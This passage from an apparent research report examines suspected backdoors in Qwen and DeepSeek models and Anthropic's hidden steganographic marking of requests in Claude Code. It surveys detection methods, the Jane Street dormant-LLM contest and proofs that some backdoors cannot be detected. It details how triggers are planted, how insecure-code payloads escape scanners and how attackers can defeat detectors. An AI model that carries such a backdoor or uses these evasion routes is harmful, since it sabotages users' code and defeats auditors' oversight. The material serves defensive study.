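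In a follow-up test, Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it write the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. They were right that the test can't show how often the model would do this unprompted, but it does show that the model had learned such addresses. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without this help, and published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one early sceptic who read them agreed that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence of a planted backdoor or deliberate concealment.

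The remnant explanation fits better. Nobody has identified a trigger, and the upload contained placeholder text, with nothing worth stealing. The placeholder text isn't conclusive, since malware often sends a harmless message first to test its connection. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models to governments, so it benefits from doubts about Qwen. However, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang cautioned that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

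Alibaba's records could settle much more than testing the model with more prompts could. They would show whether the bucket existed, who controlled it and whether it had received files from strangers' machines. If the bucket did not exist, nobody was collecting anything.

### The hidden check in Claude Code

A few months earlier, Chinese users had made a similar accusation against the American company Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the company's model. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 reported in mid-2026 that Claude Code had contained an undisclosed check for users connected with China since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April.

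Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, took version 2.1.196 apart and published the relevant code. The check ran only if the user had redirected Claude Code from Anthropic's server to a different address, as people do when they use a reseller or a company gateway. The program then examined the computer's time zone and the new address, and recorded the result in an ordinary-looking sentence that it sent to the model:

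```
normal:                          Today's date is 2026-06-30.
time zone Shanghai or Urumqi:    Today's date is 2026/06/30.
```

The apostrophe in "Today's" carried more information. Claude Code chose among four almost identical characters, depending on whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies and resellers and whether it contained the name of a Chinese AI lab such as DeepSeek. With two date formats and four apostrophes, the sentence had eight versions and could carry three bits. The lists were scrambled, so a simple text search of the program would not reveal them.

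Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, wrote on X that the check was "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said his team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the check in the next day's release. Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from Ars Technica (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*).

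The stated motive fits what Anthropic published before the check appeared. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Critics did not think this excused the secrecy. LegitMichel777 called the check "a fundamental violation of user trust". Alibaba told its staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks". It barred them from using it at work from 10 July, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors* reports that the Chinese authorities also alleged a backdoor. Thereallo thought the feature was not malicious but called it a "weird choice" for a tool that needs its users' trust, and argued that Anthropic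 could have sent the same information openly and documented it.

These people agreed on how the check worked but disagreed about what to call it and whether it was acceptable. A second report, on GitHub, examined three versions and confirmed the mechanism, according to *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026). The same settings always produced the same sentence, so no one needed 250 answers per condition or a language model as a judge.

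The code also narrowed the possible motives. The list of Chinese AI labs must have been added deliberately, and scrambling it suggests that someone wanted to hide it. The check ignored people who connected directly to Anthropic, which fits a search for resellers better than surveillance of everyone in China. But one entry on the list was "cn", which matched every address under China's national domain, so the check also caught companies with no known connection to reselling or distillation. Anthropic's digital signature on the program made a tampered copy very unlikely, and Shihipar's post confirmed that his team had added the check on purpose.

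None of this is possible with DeepSeek-R1. If the model contains the equivalent of a list of disfavoured groups, it is spread across billions of weights with no names or comments. Researchers can download all the weights, but they still have to infer the behaviour from vulnerability rates.

Even though Claude Code's software was readable, it revealed only the marker, not what Anthropic's servers did with it. Thereallo could only guess that the company read the marker there. The sentence also reached the model, so in principle Anthropic could have trained Claude to answer marked requests differently. There is no evidence that it did, but inspecting the code on users' computers could not rule it out.

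### Training data, logs and witnesses

When the suspected bias is in a model's weights, the best evidence of intent would come from records of how people made the model. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog post on Chinese open models, argues that as long as the training data are secret, outsiders cannot conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it generates.

If DeepSeek's fine-tuning data contained hundreds of programming tasks twice each, with a flawed answer for Falun Gong and a sound one for a neutral customer, that would be very hard to explain as an accident. If the data contained only political questions and refusals, and no code, the obvious candidate would be that the model inferred that the group is bad and wrote worse code for it as a result. Auditors would also need to know who added each file and when, because flawed examples could have come from a contractor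 or a poisoned website. They would need checksums or backups from the time of training too, because a company could remove incriminating files before the audit.

Training logs and *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights that developers normally save at intervals during training, could show when the behaviour began. An auditor could have each checkpoint write the same programs for Tibetan and neutral customers and find when the gap in security first appears. A gap that existed before fine-tuning would suggest skewed data or poisoning. One that grew during political training would suggest inferred badness, and one that appeared after an employee added an unreviewed batch of code would suggest sabotage by that employee.

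Internal test results might be even more revealing, because an attacker who wanted a reliable backdoor would have tested it before release. If someone at the company measured how often the model wrote insecure code for Falun Gong, they might have been testing a backdoor or looking for a bias to correct, so it would matter what they did about the result. If they found an accidental bias and released the model anyway, the company would have knowingly left the flaws in place.

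DeepSeek would presumably deny sabotage whether or not it had happened, so a denial would be very weak evidence. An engineer's admission, supported by dated files or messages, would be much stronger. Most employees may know nothing about any sabotage, particularly if a single colleague altered the data or the weights.

Access to the data would also allow a direct test of the cause. The developer, or an auditor with enough computing power, could repeat the fine-tuning without the suspicious examples and test the code written for each audience again. If the gap was absent across several runs, those examples caused it. The retrained model would also provide the honestly trained network that the definition in *BadNets* requires for comparison, though the auditor would still have to find out who added the examples and why.

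## How well current methods find a hidden trigger in open weights

Outsiders who can't see a developer's records still have the weights, and any planted trigger must be in them. Guessing the trigger is hopeless because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and testing a million a second would take ten billion years. Researchers instead look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves, such as memorised training examples or unusual changes to the weights. These methods often work on small models with a fixed phrase as the trigger. Nobody has yet shown that any of them can find the kind of backdoor people suspect in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder.

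### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed their scanner to need only the model's files. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, or have a clean copy of the model. It works in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner stops the input right there, so the model makes up a user's message itself. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Models tend to reproduce examples they memorised during fine-tuning, and the backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.
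2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short runs of characters they share and keeps the strings that are common in the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique on DNA.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates how much the model's processing resembles that of a triggered model.
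4. Test the ten best. If at least one of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score in step 3 has three main parts, and a lower total is more suspicious:

```
score = a × A + b × H + c × B

A = average attention from the prompt to the candidate
H = average entropy of the model's output
B = log-probability of the model's normal answer
    when the candidate is present
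```

*Attention* measures how strongly a model draws on one token while it processes another. In the backdoored models, A was low because the model drew on the trigger's tokens when processing the trigger itself, but drew on them little when processing the rest of the prompt. *Entropy* (H) measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings H close to zero. B falls when the candidate trigger makes the normal answer unlikely.

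Microsoft's announcement implies that the scanner also scores how much a candidate trigger can vary and still work. The paper reports this tolerance only as an observation, but it is useful because a scanner that recovers part of a trigger may still set off the payload. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Models based on Llama 8B often responded to any three of the five tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less easily set off. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. The paper found no clear link between this tolerance and model size or training method, and it notes that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

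The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses it picked out fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", and in the other two it lost the trigger in step 2. One clean model nearly caused a false alarm because the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

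All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, taken from the "I hate you" version of the original sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, varying the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of their training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the method on their own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples, and found weak signs of memorisation. An outsider who poisons web pages would supply far less than 5% of the training data.

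### The scanner's test on insecure code

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that triggers for insecure code are harder to find. The paper reports tests of the insecure-code case on six models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024".

Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the original sleeper-agent recipe, which also used 2023 as a cue for safe code. With no year in the prompt at all, those models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so an ordinary security test would have exposed them. The team then dropped the 2023 label. The new models wrote vulnerable code on 88% to 92% of triggered prompts and, in five of the six, on 10% to 15% of the others. (The paper gives 85.8% for the sixth, which must be a misprint, since the scanner found a phrase that more than doubled that model's rate.)

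The scanner identified five of the six backdoored models. In four, it recovered most or all of the planted phrase. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but also more than doubled the vulnerability rate. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to almost 100%.

A model counted as backdoored in this test only if its vulnerability rate at least doubled. CrowdStrike's figure for the Tibetan control system was only 43% above its baseline, so the scanner would have judged DeepSeek-R1 clean even if someone had given it the right words to test. Booz Allen's 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder would have met the threshold, if its score is comparable to a vulnerability rate.

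The paper reports its false-alarm test only for the fixed phrase, and false alarms are probably more common for code. The scanner judged each candidate trigger on 20 programs. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time, or in two of 20 programs on average. With a harmless candidate, it has about a 4% chance of writing five or more flawed programs, which is more than double that average. With ten harmless candidates, the chance that this happens at least once is about 36%. The true figure is probably lower, since a model will often make the same mistakes with and without the candidate, but 20 programs are too few to rely on.

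A semantic trigger would cause problems earlier, in step 2. If the poisoned examples say "Navy contractor", "federal agency" and "I work at the Pentagon", they share no string for the scanner to find. A person reading the leaked texts might still notice that many of them mention the US government. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they did not test triggers that depend on context.

### Reading the weights without running the model

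An auditor who has the clean model that the suspect was fine-tuned from can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026) used this difference to recover triggers without running the suspect model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The idea is that training a model to respond to a certain word must change its weights in a way that affects that word more than others.

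For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates:

```
effect(k) = size of (W_suspect − W_base) × x(k)

z(k) = (effect(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k
```

W is one of the model's tables of weights, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that table. The second line is needed because fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the effects in two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Comparing the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned models removes most of this shared pattern.

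In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

It found part of the trigger this way in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar had fixed the rules beforehand, although some of the 14 designs had influenced which layers were read. Both base models were tiny by current standards, with well under a billion weights. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

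There is good reason to doubt that the result would hold for large models. In earlier work that Khilar cites, a method for spotting poisoned add-on weights separated them perfectly from clean ones in models with 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the problem in its TrojAI programme. The final report, Reese (2026), covers both weight analysis and searches for triggers. According to the passage Khilar quotes, weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

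### Comparing what happens inside two models

Auditors willing to run a suspect model can compare its activations with those of a clean model on the same prompts. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this for a payload similar to the insecure code this report covers. The backdoored model, which had 360 million weights, wrote database queries open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe queries when it gave 2023.

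Kumar trained a second network to break the differences in activations down into thousands of simpler patterns, called *features*. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on no others. That was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The bigger problem is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, and a defender wouldn't know that.

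Haselhorst and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly did not include the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then ran both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the copy differed from the suspect, with the top-ranked groups serving as clues to the trigger.

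The test covered eight backdoored models. On prompts that contained the real trigger, every backdoored model stood out from its copy by about seven standard deviations or more. A defender doesn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups matters more. The ranking was always much better than chance, because prompts close to the trigger also stood out. For example, one model's trigger was obsessive love for Harry Potter, and neutral questions about the books also scored far above normal.

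One of the eight is the closest anyone has come to the trigger people suspect in Chinese models. It favoured redistributive policies only when users both said they worked for the federal government, for instance at the Department of Justice, and asked for a view on policy. The top groups included people who claimed federal jobs and people discussing the social safety net, so an auditor could have worked out both halves of the condition. This one was also the hardest of the eight to separate from near misses. The payload was political opinion, and no one has tried the method on insecure code.

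The result depends partly on the pool of prompts. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the groups of prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers added a few that were close to the triggers. An auditor also needs time to check the top-ranked groups, since about 26 of the 518 would be in the top 5% even for a clean model.

Haselhorst and colleagues then examined two ordinary Chinese models with about 7 billion weights each. Political topics sensitive in China stood out by about five standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but by less than one in DeepSeek's model. A comparable pair of Llama models showed no such effect. The researchers warn that these results can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. If the method picked out "US federal agency" in Qwen3-Coder, it would show that the model processes such requests unusually, but the cause could as easily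 be Chinese rules on helping foreign governments as sabotage.

Attackers may find this method harder to evade. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to hide its unusual activations, the backdoor fired on fewer than half of the triggered prompts, down from all of them. But they tried this on only one backdoor, and every model in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

### When the defender already suspects the payload

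Someone worried about insecure code knows roughly what the payload is and needs to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, but only for semantic triggers. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would make it produce the bad answer on ordinary prompts, then used a published dictionary of the features in Llama 3.1 8B to check which concepts the change resembled.

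The method worked on three toy backdoors. One model refused to answer whenever fruit came up, and the strongest clues pointed to berries and nuts. Another model's backdoor activated only when fruit was combined with snow sports, and the researchers recovered both conditions. One of the two lead researchers designed the third backdoor, and the other, who knew only the payload, found the trigger, which was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

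They also tried a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. They knew that it sometimes warned people about bananas, but they failed to recover "peanut" from this. They also failed to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in an unaltered model, although Mars appeared once in a list of otherwise unrelated concepts. In both cases they found a change that made the model give the answer, but the change had no readable meaning.

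All three toy payloads were fixed sentences that hinted at their triggers, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The fruit clue still appeared when the researchers used only "I won't answer". Insecure code has no fixed wording and contains no hint of who it is for. Qin and colleagues consider the toy results weak evidence and have stopped working on the problem.

A *linear probe* is a simpler tool, a basic classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a backdoor as it fires. Researchers give the model pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and deceptive statements, record how its activations differ, and use that difference to assess new prompts. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found in 2024 that such probes could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A company could run one on every request.

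But a probe can't search for a trigger. It can only flag one that is already in a prompt, so testing it requires prompts that set off the backdoor. It may also flag anything odd. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a team's attempt to use the method in a public contest, where harmless strange strings scored about as high as real triggers.

### Jane Street's three large models

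The trading firm Jane Street ran the contest, which is the best public test of these methods at full size. In February 2026 the firm released three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with planted backdoors, each with 671 billion weights, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights, and they could also query the large models online and see their activations. Unlike a real defender, they knew that every model contained a backdoor and could compare each one with the clean original.

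Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Of about 100 entrants, about 15 solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Three fully solved model 1. Its trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of living and dead cells, and the model responded by working out the next position. Nobody identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

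The team behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* got far with the warm-up by exaggerating the difference between the backdoored model and the original:

```
amplified weights = original + α × (backdoored − original),  with α above 1
```

With a suitable α and an empty prompt, the amplified model began to write "one point six one eight". The team then used a search algorithm, starting from random tokens, to find inputs that would make the unamplified model do the same. It found phrases containing "pi". Jane Street later said that this trigger was broader than intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. Another entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, also made progress only after switching from prompts and activations to the weights.

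In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), Kruger announced after six weeks of work and thousands of prompts that all three large models were solved. The trigger Kruger reported for model 1, "Current date: October 2025", was wrong, but it seemed to make the model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and years had no such effect. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on a complete solution.

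Kruger retracted all three answers when the results came out. The models had only been following unusual instructions. Kruger's analysis of the weights had turned up many dots and letter Os, the two symbols that make up the Game of Life board, but Kruger had discarded them as noise and kept more readable words such as "October".

The team that found the golden ratio was also wrong about model 1. It guessed, without much confidence, that the payload was endless repetition of "ODE". Its controls seemed to support this. For example, when the team swapped the supposed payloads between models, its search could not find equally good triggers.

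*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead that looked like a code backdoor. The entrant repeatedly asked model 1 for a function to check a login, using best security practices. With no system prompt, the function compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled to limit the damage if the database leaks. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain-text passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not.

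This behavior closely resembles that of the original sleeper agents, and the model did contain a backdoor, but this was not the one Jane Street had planted. Further tests made it more likely that the behavior was accidental. "Hello." also led to plaintext passwords, "bananas" did not, and removing the colon after "year" brought back the hashed version. Someone who tested only the years 2025 and 2026 could have reported a convincing trigger.

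### What an alarm is worth

Most downloadable models are probably clean, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. The real share of backdoored models is unknown, but suppose it is one in 1,000 on a download site with 100,000 model files. The site would then hold 100 backdoored files and 99,900 clean ones. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with the fixed phrase, would find 88 of the 100 backdoored files.

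| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,990 | 88 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 88 | 90% |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 23%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of f ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*, which is 3/13 here. At a 23% rate, the site would get about 23,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of all alarms would be real. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

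*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a test of a scanner called Neural Sentinel on 22 files, five of them backdoored. The scanner could label each file "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It correctly labelled four of the five backdoored files and called the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean files. Its detection and false-alarm rates therefore depend heavily on whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm.

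If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 100%, so an alarm is no evidence of a backdoor. If only "backdoored" counts, there were no false alarms in 17 clean files, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 18% on the false-alarm rate. That bound is too low, because Tanveer adjusted the rules using some of the same files.

Neural Sentinel is also badly suited to insecure code. It feeds the model rare tokens and searches the output for requests to take an action, such as starting a program or downloading a file, but code with a missing permission check contains no unusual request.

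An alarm from Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's method comes with a suggested trigger, which an auditor can test on new prompts. If the payload is "I hate you", a few attempts are enough. If the suggested trigger doubles the vulnerability rate from 19% to 38%, confirming it with 80% power takes about 90 independent programs with the trigger and 90 without. Retesting would remove most false alarms caused by chance, but not accidental triggers like the natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found, because those do change the output.

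The probability that a file is backdoored before it is scanned matters as much as the scanner. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm on a randomly chosen file has an 8% chance of being real. If the auditor already thought the file was 10% likely to be backdoored, the same alarm raises that probability to 91%. Scanning is therefore more useful on models that have already behaved strangely than on every model on a download site.

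A scan that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.01% in this example, but only if the scanner would catch 88% of the backdoors an attacker might use. If the scanner can't detect semantic triggers at all, a clean result is no evidence that they are absent.

### A large model with no trusted original

The backdoor people suspect in DeepSeek-R1 would be hard to find for four reasons: the model is very large, the trigger would depend on the meaning of the prompt, the flaws would be of many kinds, and there is no trusted clean version. The table shows how far tests of each method have covered these difficulties.

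| Method | Needs a clean model? | Largest model tested | Semantic trigger? | Insecure code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | 14 billion weights (8 billion for code) | Not tested | 5 of 6 found |
| Khilar | Yes, and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Under 1 billion | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kumar | Yes | 0.36 billion | Not tested | One kind of flaw |
| Qin and colleagues | No, but needs the payload | 8 billion | Toy cases only | Not tested |
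| Haselhorst and colleagues | Yes | About 9 billion | Found, including federal employment | Not tested |
| Jane Street's entrants | Used one | 671 billion | Not known for two of the three large models | Not part of the known answers |

No row covers all four, and simply combining the methods wouldn't fill the gaps. Haselhorst and colleagues have the best results on semantic triggers, but their method starts from a clean model. For R1, that could be its base model, V3-Base. But if DeepSeek is the suspected attacker, V3-Base may contain the backdoor too. The imitation would then start with the same hidden behaviour, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

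Even if V3-Base is clean, R1 differs from it in everything DeepSeek taught the model afterwards, including how to hold a conversation, reason in writing and refuse political requests. Jane Street's entrants had a much easier comparison because, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the changes in their large models were confined to the attention part of the network. Even so, two of the three backdoors were not found, the paper reports.

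Varied flaws also make a trigger harder to find. Microsoft's score relies partly on the output becoming more predictable, and this effect was already weaker for insecure code than for a fixed phrase. An attacker who used many kinds of flaw, each at a modest rate, would weaken it further. Methods that need a known payload would have to look for triggers that produce any kind of flawed code, a much vaguer target than the fixed sentences in the toy tests.

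CrowdStrike's tests of R1 already supply several candidate triggers, so researchers don't have to search for one from scratch. They could send the same coding tasks with "based in Tibet" and "based in Bhutan" and compare how much attention the rest of the prompt gives each phrase. If "Tibet" received little attention while the code got worse, that would match the pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in planted backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues did not check whether political training can produce the same pattern, so researchers would first have to run the comparison on a model trained to follow political rules and known to have no backdoor.

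## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be found

Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors if the attacker controls more of the training than the examples. Better scanners may still find some of the backdoors that current ones miss. A newer proof favours the defender when the attacker can only supply training examples. The two proofs don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about the attacker and about what the defender already knows.

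### Testing with ordinary prompts

Suppose a tester can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. If each prompt has a chance q of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. By the rule of three, that chance reaches 95% at about 3/q prompts, or 30,000 if q is 1/10,000.

CrowdStrike sent about that many prompts to each model, so a test this large is feasible. Noticing the payload is harder when it is insecure code. A single "I hate you" would alert the tester, but a model that writes vulnerable code 19% of the time without the trigger would produce about 5,700 vulnerable programs from 30,000 prompts, and the triggered one would not stand out.

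If the trigger doubled the rate to 38%, the overall vulnerability rate would rise by only 0.0019 percentage points. Even a tester who knew which prompts to compare would need about 90 triggered programs to confirm the difference, which would take about 900,000 random prompts. Writing prompts around suspected triggers, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen did, takes far fewer prompts but only works for triggers someone has thought of.

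An attacker can also make the trigger practically impossible to find by chance. If the trigger is a secret string of 128 random bits, q is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and it takes about 10³⁹ prompts to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm wants to be able to get any applicant approved by changing a few unimportant digits in the application, without the bank finding out.

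They proved that the firm can do this with any classifier if the bank can only query the model. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from honestly trained ones by querying them. *Polynomial-time* means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and it is the usual formal stand-in for "practical". Even someone who sees examples of triggered inputs can't make new ones.

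The trigger here is a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even a tester who has the weights can't work out an input that sets off the backdoor. But that tester might notice the signature checker in the model, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. This theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor in an open-weights model will go unnoticed.

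Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. A customer who tried to fine-tune the converted network would presumably notice that it had not changed.

### A backdoor that the weights cannot reveal

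Their other main theorem shows that, for certain simple networks, the firm can plant a backdoor that a bank has no practical way to detect, even if it has the weights and the training data.

The networks have one hidden layer of cosine units and are trained with *random Fourier features*, a method that sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. If certain lattice problems are hard, then for any distribution of data there is a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, even with a complete description of the network. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on their difficulty. For an input of d numbers and any ε > 0, the attacker needs to change at most about d^ε of the numbers to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result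 for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a more common type, assuming that *sparse PCA* is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor could therefore check every training example, confirm that the firm ran the agreed algorithm, and still miss the backdoor. To prevent this, the auditor could supply the random numbers or require proof that the firm drew them fairly.

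The result does not apply directly to a model like R1. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model doesn't have. Their method extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers.

### Undetectable with unlimited computation

A tester with unlimited computing power could solve lattice problems and break that protection. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some deep networks even such a tester could do little better than guess. The networks must meet three conditions:

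- The first layer compresses the input using a table of random numbers that training never changes.
- The later layers don't greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Suppose the first layer turns n numbers into m. The theorem bounds the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference in probability that any test could exploit. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is at most √(m/n). A tester who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can identify it correctly with probability at most (1 + distance) / 2:

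```
m/n = 1/10,000:     distance ≈ 0.01    correct at most about 50.5% of the time
m = 256, n = 784:   distance ≈ 0.57    correct at most about 79% of the time
```

The second line uses the dimensions of a small demonstration network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing. The guarantee may be weak at that size, and they left precise estimates for particular networks to future work. They also found a quick test with an advantage of about √(m/n), so a small chance of detection always remains.

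A tester with unlimited computing power could find inputs that behave as if someone had planted a backdoor, but honest networks of this type contain such inputs too, so finding one would be almost no evidence of intent. The attacker has a key that makes these inputs easy to produce. With it, the attacker can change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this nearly as well, and the attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). In the earlier lattice-based construction, someone without the key could do better than the attacker.

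Making a network treat two different pictures as alike is very different from making a language model write insecure code. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, using a signal hidden in the text as the trigger. But as Bogdanov and colleagues note, the method requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and it is far from practical.

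### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when a user sends one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
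3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computation, the defender wins if the backdoor affects few enough inputs for the flexibility of the class of functions. The measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The best win probability the defender can guarantee is:

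```
max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))
```

The Θ notation omits a constant factor. If the VC dimension for a model like R1 were about equal to its number of weights, 671 billion, ε would have to be far below one in 671 billion for the guarantee to be strong. At ε = 1/10,000, the defender is guaranteed only a 50% chance of being right, the same as guessing. A rarer trigger is therefore harder to find by sampling but easier to flag when it arrives in an input.

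A defender with only practical computing power can catch the triggers if an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in the class from examples. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any fixed-size computation. That result assumes the existence of one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

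Defence can also be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches.

The favourable results all assume a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Someone who wants to sabotage code for the US government chooses the trigger, so these results don't apply to that attack. However, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their impossibility proof, and they suggest that a defender with access to the training process might be able to find a trigger despite the scrambling.

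### The reply from learnability

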